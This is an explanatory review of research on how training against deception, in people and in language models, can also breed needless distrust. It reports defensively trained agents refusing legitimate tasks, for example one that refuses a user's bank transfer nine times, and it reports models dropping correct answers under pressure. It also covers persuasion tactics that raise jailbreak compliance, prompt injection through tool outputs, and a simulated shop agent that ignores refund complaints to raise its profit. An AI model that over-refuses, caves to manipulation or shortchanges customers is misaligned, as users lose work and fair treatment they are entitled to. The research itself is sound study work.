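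None of these studies measured trust between colleagues before and after a campaign. The closest measures are perceived fairness, which concerns the employer, and stress and confidence, which concern the employee. Brunken and colleagues recorded some signs of suspicion during the company's tests. Some employees thought the security department was reading their calendars to choose convincing emails, while others enjoyed the exercise. Several business units objected to attacking their own colleagues, and the company dropped the idea of sending fake messages that promised bonuses or announced new data protection rules.

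That decision suggests a test. A company could randomly assign departments to receive fake attacks that appear to come from a colleague, fake attacks that appear to come from an outside firm, or none. Over the following month, it could measure how quickly each department's staff answered ordinary requests from one another. If Volkamer and colleagues are right, the departments that received attacks in a colleague's name should answer more slowly or ask for more confirmation. The company would need only the times of its internal messages, not their contents.

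## Training against lies, misinformation and fraud

Nobody has yet sent honest visitors to trained employees. But researchers in related fields have trained people to judge suspects' denials, news headlines, and messages about money, and have often tested them on both honest and deceptive material. Training that mostly lists signs of deception often makes people doubt honest material too, though some courses have avoided this.

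### Judging suspects

Police investigators usually interview a suspect before deciding whether to interrogate them. The manual for the Reid technique, an influential American method, lists signs of lying to look for, such as slouching, avoiding eye contact or giving answers that sound rehearsed. Its promoters claim that trained investigators can tell truth from lies with 85% accuracy. Untrained people average about 54% in experiments where guessing would give 50%.

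A false alarm at this stage exposes an innocent person to a hostile interrogation. *On the Psychology of Confessions* (Kassin, 2005) describes a Florida man whom detectives suspected of murder because he blushed and seemed embarrassed. He had a social anxiety disorder. He confessed after 16 hours of interrogation, but a judge later threw out the confession. When Kassin asked investigators whether their methods might make innocent people confess, they most often said no, because they did not interrogate innocent people.

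*I'm Innocent!* (Kassin and Fong, 1999) tested the effect of training students in the Reid technique. Sixteen people either committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting or breaking into a computer, or did something similar but innocent, and all of them denied any crime when questioned. Forty students watched recordings of the denials, some of them after the training. The trained students were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgements. According to Kassin, the training had made them more inclined to judge people guilty.

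Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, showed the same recordings to 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario. Each watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, and knew that between a quarter and three-quarters were lying. The investigators were no better than students at telling liars from honest suspects. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) report that the investigators were more confident than the students and more likely to call an honest suspect a liar. Investigators with more experience and training were more inclined to judge suspects deceitful, but were no more accurate.

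The link with experience is a correlation, and years of dealing with suspects may have taught the investigators to expect lies. If most of the people they question are guilty, some of that suspicion may be sensible. Both experiments also used recordings of the same 16 suspects, so the results may depend on those recordings. The criminologist J. Pete Blair found a large improvement from training that included the Reid technique when observers watched interviews from real theft cases.

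*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 experiments that compared trained with untrained people. Training raised overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. In the eleven experiments that reported accuracy on lies and true statements separately, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations but on true statements by only 0.06, which could easily be chance.

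If training had only made people more suspicious, their accuracy on true statements would have fallen. It stayed about the same on average, so people did learn something, but they used it to catch more lies and not to clear more honest speakers. The average also conceals a large difference between courses that taught signs of lying and courses that taught signs of honesty:

| What the training taught | Experiments | Change in accuracy on lies | Change in accuracy on true statements |
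|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of lying | 6 | +0.55 | −0.05 |
| Signs of honesty | 4 | +0.25 | +0.78 |

(The changes are in standard deviations.) Teaching signs of honesty greatly reduced false alarms, perhaps because these courses taught more reliable signs. All of them had people examine what a speaker said, such as how detailed and logical the account was, while most courses on lying covered body language or tone of voice, which reveal little. Hauch and colleagues warn that the training may simply have made people more trusting, but in that case accuracy on lies should have fallen, and it did not.

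Hauch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Masip and colleagues taught people signs that were useless for telling lies from truth. Those taught supposed signs of lying called more statements lies, and those taught supposed signs of honesty called more of them true. A security course made up entirely of warning signs could therefore make staff more suspicious even if none of the signs worked.

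Hauch and colleagues also found that courses of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect. Telling people whether each judgement was right improved accuracy by only 0.19 standard deviations, perhaps because it did not tell them which signs to use. This may limit how much feedback can reduce false alarms about visitors and callers, whose lies give fewer reliable signs than a fake web address does.

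### Inoculation against misinformation

Psychological inoculation is modeled on vaccination. It shows people weakened examples of manipulation and explains how they mislead, so that people can resist real attempts. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed the best-known version for misinformation, an online game called *Bad News*. They hoped that teaching people to recognize general techniques would protect them against false stories they had never seen.

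Early tests seemed to support this. In an experiment by Basol and colleagues, 196 people rated the reliability of a set of tweets, played either *Bad News* or Tetris, and then rated the tweets again. Those who had played *Bad News* gave false tweets lower ratings the second time. But the set contained 18 false tweets and only three true ones, too few to show whether the players had also become more suspicious of true tweets.

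In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated headlines on a scale, so the researchers could treat each point as a cutoff between "false" and "true". For each cutoff, they calculated the share of true headlines and the share of false headlines a person would accept. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

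Getting better at telling true from false moves a person to a higher curve, whereas becoming more cautious only moves them along the same one. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made people more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) found the same in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*. Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment, using 24 false tweets and eight true ones. Across 353 participants, playing *Bad News* lowered ratings of false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and ratings of true tweets by 0.51. The area under the curve, which measures how well people tell true tweets from false ones, did not change. The results were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on this ability as if it had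 one.

Both groups saw three false tweets for every true one, so this ratio cannot explain why *Bad News* players changed more than Tetris players. The ratio could make anyone suspicious, though, and the Tetris players did become slightly more cautious the second time. One of the four teams found a larger drop for false tweets (0.64) than for true ones (0.36), although the difference was barely significant.

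Inoculation researchers, including van der Linden, responded with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes their conclusion that inoculation does this "without inducing response bias", meaning it doesn't make people more suspicious in general. On that view, organisations can use inoculation widely without spreading distrust.

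### Why the analyses disagree

The two reanalyses cover different experiments. Simchon and colleagues included videos as well as games, and perhaps only some kinds of inoculation improve discrimination. With many experiments, researchers can also detect a gain that is too small to show up among a few hundred people.

The choice of headlines may matter just as much. Suppose a test's false headlines use frightening language and its true ones are dull. A player who has learned to distrust frightening language will reject more false headlines and keep accepting the true ones, which looks like better discrimination. If the true headlines are frightening too, the same player will reject both kinds. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no improvement specifically when the two sets were comparable. Phishing tests have the same weakness, since people raise more false alarms about honest emails that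 resemble phishing.

Researchers also ask different questions, some about whether a headline is true and others about whether it is reliable or manipulative. A true headline can be manipulative, so a player who calls it manipulative may have learned exactly what the game teaches, but a test of truth would count that answer as a false alarm. The same problem arises when an employee correctly notices time pressure in an honest email and the test asks only whether the email is fraudulent.

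Average ratings, which most of the original studies used, can also mislead. Suppose people accept 98% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, and then become more cautious by half a standard deviation. They will now accept about 94% of true headlines and 31% of false ones. They are no better at telling the two apart, as measured by d′, but they seem to be, because belief in false headlines has fallen by 19 percentage points and belief in true ones by only four. This may explain why early studies looked more favourable than the first reanalysis. It doesn't explain why the later reanalysis, by Simchon and colleagues, also looked more favourable, because it used signal detection theory too.

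The later analysis is better evidence on whether inoculation works in general, because it includes far more people and experiments. The evidence for *Bad News* is weaker, especially when true headlines look like false ones. That case matters most to employers, because skilled attackers imitate honest messages. The dispute would be easier to settle if both groups of researchers agreed on a set of matched headlines and ran new experiments with them.

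*Bad News* developers Roozenbeek and van der Linden have also tried to improve their games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024), they and Leder, Schellinger and other colleagues acknowledge that the games may affect how people judge real news and that the benefits fade quickly without practice. The team added exercises with feedback, which improved people's ability to tell misinformation from real news. This fits the results from the phishing game in which players practised on both real and fake addresses.

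### Tips, fact-checks and the cost of doubt

Most people never play an inoculation game, but many see fact-checks and lists of tips. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation. They report that all three made people less likely to believe false information but also made factual information less credible to them. News coverage about misinformation teaches few skills, and may work mainly by reminding people that false stories are common. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an earlier experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading posts also lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

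Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what people stop believing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. For example, people who reject sound evidence about vaccines may endanger their own health and other people's, which may do more harm than believing that phone masts cause COVID-19.

### Educating consumers about fraud

Fraud education is closer to training at work, because consumers also receive messages that ask them to do something. Kubilay and colleagues (2023) studied phone scams in Kenya, where many people use their phones to send and save money. Participants judged 12 messages, some scams and some genuine. After six messages, a randomly chosen half of the participants received tips based on earlier public awareness campaigns, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can You Spot a Scam?*. Only 2% of people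 classified all 12 correctly.

The tips helped people identify more scams but also made them reject more genuine messages, so their ability to tell the two apart did not improve significantly. *Financial fraud in developing countries*, a column about the experiment, attributes part of this to official messages that contain features the tips warn about.

Interactive training has produced better results. Robb and Wendel's *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* (2021) describes scams in which fraudsters pose as the US Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions, as among the most common forms of government imposter fraud. In a related study with Marti DeLiema, Robb and Wendel tested interactive training on both fraudulent and honest communications. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*, trained people opened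 fewer suspicious links and did not become more distrustful of honest emails and websites. The benefit declined after two weeks.

Both studies taught people to recognise fraud, but their results on honest messages were opposite. Practice may explain the difference, but the studies also differed in their participants, countries and messages. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to give one group tips and another interactive exercises on the same advice, then test both on the same messages.

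Repeating the lesson can make protection last longer. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, gave a representative sample of American adults short online lessons about investment fraud. The lessons reduced susceptibility, but after three months the effect remained only among people who had received a reminder. A summary by Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) reports that people also knew more about investment fraud afterwards, so the lessons did more than make them nervous.

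The largest trial, reported in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026), followed real use of a financial service among 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda. It tested a game in which users listened to an interactive story on an ordinary phone and practised spotting scams and responding to them. Trained users saved and borrowed more through mobile money and felt safer using it, according to GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*, even though fraud warnings could frighten people away from such services.

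People were using their own money, so this is stronger evidence than a quiz would be that training need not create general distrust. But it does not measure false alarms directly. A user could save more and still hang up on every legitimate call from the phone company.

### How closely these tests resemble a request for help

In all three fields, people have sometimes caught more deception after training but also rejected more honest material. Practice with both honest and deceptive material, or lessons on what honest accounts look like, usually worked better than warnings or lists of tips. Inoculation is the least settled, but its critics and developers now agree that tests of it have to include honest items.

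Tests that use headlines may overstate how often a more suspicious employee would refuse a request in person, because they leave out the embarrassment of refusing someone. A reader who doubts a true headline disappoints nobody and can change their mind later, while an employee who doubts a colleague has to say so or leave the request unanswered.

Lie detection experiments involve real people, but the observers decide only whether a suspect is lying, and a mistake has no consequences for them. They also cannot phone anyone to check the story. Questioning suspects directly does not seem to improve accuracy. In an experiment Kassin describes, police officers who questioned guilty and innocent students themselves were no more accurate than officers who watched the recordings. An employee at the door would probably gain more from checking with the visitor's manager than from asking the visitor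 more questions.

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes the closest match, an experiment on telephone fraud. Volunteers called 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. They warned some about one type of fraud, warned others about a different type, and asked the rest about television. Two or four weeks later, the same people received a mock fraud call of the first type. Both warnings reduced susceptibility. People warned about that exact fraud were more likely to refuse outright, while those warned about the different type were more often sceptical. Only the specific warning seemed to lose its effect over time.

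This complicates the case for narrow training. A specific warning should affect fewer honest requests, but an employer may have to repeat it more often, and employees may flatly refuse the honest callers it does affect instead of asking them a few questions. The experiment could have tested the effect on honest callers by adding an honest call that resembled the fraud, such as an appeal from a real charity.

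## Language models and persuasion in conversation

Most experiments with visitors and callers left out honest people, but researchers can easily include them when they test how a language model responds to persuasion. They can run the same conversation thousands of times and change only whether the user is right. They can then count how often the model gives in to a user who is wrong or wants something forbidden, and how often it rejects a true correction or an honest request.

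### How chat models learn to help and to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict human text and then trains it on preferences. People, or another model in their place, compare two answers to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. The preferred answer is the more helpful one for most messages, but a refusal when the request breaks the developer's rules.

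People give higher ratings to answers that affirm what they said, according to research cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). Training on these preferences can therefore teach a model to agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. Models sometimes drop a correct answer when a user merely asks, "Are you sure?" Users can also talk a model out of a rule, for example by claiming authority.

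Some persuasion techniques that work on people also work on language models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, held 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation included a request that the models should have refused, and half also used one of seven principles of persuasion. The principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Reciprocity, which Bullée blames for some successful attacks on employees, had one of the smaller effects, raising compliance from 24% to 31%.

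The researchers chose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes granted, so 35.3% is not a general rate of rule-breaking. They suggest that models learn these habits from human text, in which people often defer to experts and return favours. Because none of the requests was acceptable, the experiment cannot show whether a model that resists flattery would also refuse an honest, polite user.

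### A bias towards calling statements true

Like people, models tend to assume that what they read is honest. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Markowitz and Hancock in which early models judged between 67% and 99% of statements to be true. In a later study, models that reason before answering had a weaker bias, judging an average of 59.3% of statements to be true. But reasoning models gave in to pressure about as much as other models, and giving in lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

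Larger models are not necessarily better judges of honesty. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models given simple instructions tended to call texts truthful whatever the writer's intention. Larger models had the same bias and were not notably more accurate.

Instructions can change how often a model calls messages lies without making it better at telling lies from honest messages. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which models used written theories of deception to judge messages. Levine's truth-default theory generally made them call more messages honest, whether or not they were. A theory about whether a speaker's claims can be verified made them call more messages lies in four of five datasets. Masip and colleagues found similar shifts in people who had learned useless signs of lying or honesty.

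### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to accept good persuasion and resist bad persuasion. They began by having two small open models discuss trivia questions. The models were Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Each model first answered alone, because a model that saw the other's answer usually adopted it. The models then took turns as persuader and listener. The persuader argued from logic, emotion or claimed expertise, and the listener had instructions either to agree or to resist.

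At each turn the researchers generated a reply for every role, so each question produced a tree of conversations up to four turns long. A reply's score was the sum of the scores of all the replies that branched from it, plus one point if its own answer was correct. A reply that only said "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to correct answers later.

The researchers then compared alternative replies to the same turn. If two replies gave different answers, they formed a training pair, with the higher-scoring reply marked as preferred. Some pairs rewarded a model for keeping a correct answer under pressure, and others for giving up a wrong one. The researchers first trained the models to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make each preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

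The researchers used these pairs to train three versions of each model. The resist-only version learned only from examples of holding firm, the accept-only version only from examples of changing its answer, and the balanced version from equal numbers of both. The table shows averages over three training runs for the largest model they tested, Llama-3.1-70B.

| Version | Adopted misinformation | Correct before "Are you sure?" | Correct after it | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a true correction |
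|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The resist-only model adopted the least misinformation, but it accepted only 13.7% of true corrections. Judging it on misinformation alone is like judging employees by click rate alone, which favours someone who deletes every email. In some runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all, which explains its low accuracy even before anyone challenged it. The balanced model adopted slightly more misinformation than the resist-only model but did better than the original on every measure in the table.

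After resist-only training, Mistral-7B kept 65% of its correct answers under bad persuasion, up from 25%, but accepted only 22% of true corrections, down from 66%. It became much more cautious but no better at telling good persuasion from bad. If rejecting bad persuasion counts as a hit and failing to accept a true correction as a false alarm, d′ hardly changed (from about −0.3 to −0.4), while the criterion fell from about 0.5 to −0.6. Balanced training raised Mistral-7B's d′ to about 0.3, which is still low, and Llama-3.1-70B's from about 0.4 to 1.3.

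Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also predicted whether a balanced model would change its answer, with about 96% accuracy, using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing probabilities is a sensible way to settle a trivia question, where training has given the model relevant knowledge. It would help much less with a caller who claims to be a technician, because nothing in the model's training shows who is calling.

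The researchers then had Llama-3.1-70B discuss trivia questions with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Both answered alone first, so the model that spoke first in the discussion was the first to see the other's answer. When the stronger model went first, the weaker one often talked it out of correct answers. The pair's accuracy in that order was 8.7 percentage points lower than when the weaker model went first, a difference of about four-fifths of the accuracy gap between the two models.

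Balanced training of the stronger model nearly removed this effect and raised the pair's average accuracy over both orders from 71.7% to 74.2%. A partner trained only to resist persuasion made the pair worse, because it always disagreed and sometimes refused to answer. The benefit of balanced training carried over to commonsense questions, where the gap between the two orders shrank from 5.3 to 0.8 points.

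### Over-correction in later models

Later studies confirm that training a model to resist users can make it reject true corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. A simulated user then suggested the right answer but said it was unsure. Models trained on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with a method that improved their reasoning accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. An unsure user offers no evidence, however, so it is debatable how often a model should accept such a suggestion.

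In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing pressure and evidence separately. If a model's first answer was right, a user insisted on a wrong one without giving a reason. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note supporting the right one. The four open models they tested abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given evidence.

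Training against pressure worked in three of the four models. It also made each of those three less responsive to evidence on three of the four sets of questions, for at least one of the two ways the researchers presented the evidence. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a set of fact-checking questions. It abandoned correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but its use of evidence fell by about 50 points. The same training improved both behaviours on questions about little-known people and things, so the loss was not inevitable.

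Ma and colleagues also trained models on both goals together, much as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had done. This helped, but every model still had at least one set of questions on which the two behaviours did not improve together. So training on both goals works better than training on resistance alone, but it does not reliably solve the problem.

Honest users have another disadvantage. Before any of this training, the models were 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to correct themselves when the user presented evidence as a personal opinion than when the same evidence came as a reference note.

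Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer commercial models. They added a suggested answer to each question and attributed it to either the user or a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. Half the suggestions corrected answers the model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions attributed to the user, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions were attributed to a trustworthy source, Opus 5 adopted only 27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would score far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but that test would not show how seldom Opus 5 accepted suggestions from trustworthy sources.

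Models may differ in this way because some hold their first answers more strongly. But instructing a single model to be less sycophantic had the same two effects. The more the instructions reduced agreement with the user, the more they reduced agreement with reliable sources (a correlation of 0.87 among the commercial models).

Sycophancy in language models may have less to do with a desire for approval than the word implies. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answers or that only an independent grader would. A user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. The models also followed false claims from other sources, more often when the source was described as having a better track record. When a user and a reliable source suggested different wrong answers, the models usually chose the source's answer. These results suggest that models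 treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

The two behaviours also depend partly on the same parts of a model. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 parameters to zero in each of two small open models, choosing them only for their role in sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less often, but also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Their performance on other tasks hardly changed.

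### Room to reconsider

Time to reason can make pressure useful. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, without giving a reason, that their answer seemed wrong. Suppose a model first answers a share a of the questions correctly. When challenged, it abandons a share k of those correct answers and corrects a share r of its wrong ones. Its accuracy then changes by:

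(1 − a)r − ak

Qwen3-4B initially answered 66% of questions correctly. When its replies were limited to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by about 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6). With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly.

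The formula also shows why a more accurate model can lose more accuracy when challenged: it has more correct answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to fix. The same tendency to change answers can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

Lee also tried to reduce caving by altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity. The strongest alteration cut caving from 6.1% of right answers to none, but also cut corrections from 13.8% of wrong answers to 1.5%. In this test, the model had to answer without reasoning first. In other tests, an internal signal linked to correcting wrong answers also helped predict caving when replies were short, but not when the models could finish reasoning. Developers may therefore have a better chance of reducing caving without reducing corrections if models can reason before they answer. Lee tested only models of up to eight billion parameters,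 so this may not hold for larger ones.

### Consistency training

Another approach is to train a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to plain questions, then added a user's preference for a wrong answer to each question and trained the model to respond as it had before. This reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models without lowering their accuracy on the plain questions.

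The accuracy test did not include users who suggested the right answer. A model that has learned to answer as if the user had said nothing may also ignore a user who is right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much.

They used the same method to make models keep their rules when a user disguised a forbidden request. On one set of harmful requests, the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash granted fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered substantially fewer honest requests that merely looked harmful. A gentler method, which made the model's internal activity consistent instead of its words, had the opposite strengths. These are the averages over two tests of each kind:

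| What training made consistent | Harmful requests granted | Honest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's words | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |

The researchers chose honest requests that were easy to mistake for harmful ones, so the model would refuse a far smaller share of honest requests in ordinary use. They also left out a standard remedy, which is to train the model on helpful answers to such requests. Developers can keep both kinds of error low, at least on some tests. Anthropic reports that in tests related to users' wellbeing, its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of clearly risky requests and refused no more than 0.075% of harmless ones.

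### A shop run by a language model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a model in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Nearly all the customers were employees, and many tried to trick the model.

In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, customers persuaded the model to give them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. When an employee asked why the shop offered a staff discount if almost all its customers were staff, the model announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant ordinary requests.

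For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It changed their instructions and tools but did not train them to run a shop or resist manipulation. The shopkeeper could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second model acted as its manager and had to approve financial decisions.

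After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The manager turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which returned some of the money to customers. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the manager, and gives more credit to the compulsory checks.

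Those checks led to higher prices and longer waits. Some of this left honest customers worse off, but the shop's earlier offers had often been too cheap or too optimistic to honour. Anthropic did not report how many reasonable requests the shop refused. It also changed several things at once, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each change contributed.

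The shopkeeper remained easy to deceive in less familiar situations, where a rule about discounts offered no protection. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular choice, and the model believed it. The model then announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had grown into AI-run shops and cafes by June 2026. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, also runs a simulated vending business in which models compete for profit. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 after a simulated year, partly by ignoring complaints from customers who should have received refunds.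 The first shopkeeper failed to make a profit, but it would have treated a customer with an honest complaint better than Claude Opus 5 did.

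## AI agents and instructions hidden in what they read

Customers fooled the shopkeeper in Project Vend by talking to it, but an AI agent can also be misled by text it reads while working. An agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as an email account, a file system or a web browser. The model calls a tool and reads the result (the tool output) before choosing its next step. Anyone who can get text into a tool output, by sending an email or editing a web page, can attempt prompt injection, which means planting instructions in that text for the model to follow. A planted instruction might make an agent that is summarising someone's inbox forward a private message to a stranger.

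### Guidance an agent should follow

An agent can't protect its user by ignoring every instruction it reads, because some tasks require following them. One task in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents, is to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the user's rent payment to match. If the same file also asked for the user's bank statements, the agent should ignore that. Since both instructions are in the same file, the agent has to judge whether each one serves what the user asked for. Even that may not be enough, because a forged notice giving a new account number would appear to serve it too.

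Developers usually start by ranking the sources of instructions. In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues describe in *IH-Challenge* (2026), the model provider's rules come first. Next come the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and finally anything in a tool output. If B₀ is the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ is the set that would satisfy source i, the model works down the ranking like this:

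Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction whenever it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. Taken literally, this rule would let many attacks through. An agent asked to summarise an inbox could also follow a hidden instruction to forward it to a stranger, unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule that treats outside content as data, never as instructions. This rule blocks the attack, but taken literally it would also stop an agent from entering a confirmation code when a website asks for one.

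### How defensive training works

Chen and colleagues built on SecAlign, a method that teaches a model the stricter rule. An ordinary training example might ask for a recipe and supply the name of a dish, "Omelette". The researchers add an unrelated instruction to the data, such as "What are the origins of yoga?", and pair the altered example with two replies. The preferred reply answers the original request with an omelette recipe, and the rejected one answers only the planted question.

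The model reads the contaminated version, and DPO, the method that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used, makes the recipe more likely relative to the answer about yoga. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

−log σ(β × [log(p(recipe)/p₀(recipe)) − log(p(yoga)/p₀(yoga))])

Here p is the probability the model in training gives to a reply, and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. The quantity shrinks as the recipe becomes more probable relative to the yoga answer.

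A model can also learn the wrong rule from such pairs. SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and Chen and colleagues found that the open model Llama-3.3-70B learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request. A model trained this way returned an empty reply when asked to adjust the rent.

They fixed this by putting about half the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and by training the model on its own replies instead of an older model's. With only one of these changes, the model completed just 15.5% of tasks.

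| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| Original SecAlign | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

The original SecAlign stopped every attack but left the model unable to do most of its work. Meta-SecAlign greatly increased task completion only in this model, which had often failed to produce a usable command or had kept repeating itself. On three other models, the training lowered task completion by one to two percentage points.

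Chen and colleagues also tested how the model handled honest text that looks like an instruction. The trained model correctly rewrote commands without carrying them out 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. But the test contained no guidance that the model should have followed, so it could not measure false alarms.

### The Autonomy Tax

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) makes the strongest case that defensive training damages agents. Li and Zhao tested small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 97 AgentDojo tasks, with up to ten steps per task. The defences were StruQ (which puts instructions and outside text in different tags), a version of SecAlign, and Meta's published model.

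| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Refused at first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 1.0% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 0% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 1.0% |

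An agent takes its first step before it has read any tool output, so these early failures cannot be reactions to an attack. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, Llama-3 with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed tools for doing so. The StruQ models mostly produced commands that the software couldn't read.

A model could recover from a bad first step because the software let it try again. Llama-3 with StruQ started correctly on only 22.7% of tasks but completed 80.4%, so it must have recovered on at least about three-quarters of the tasks it started badly. Mistral with SecAlign started more than half its tasks correctly but finished almost none. In one example, it checked a bank balance as asked, then refused nine times in a row to make the transfer the user wanted.

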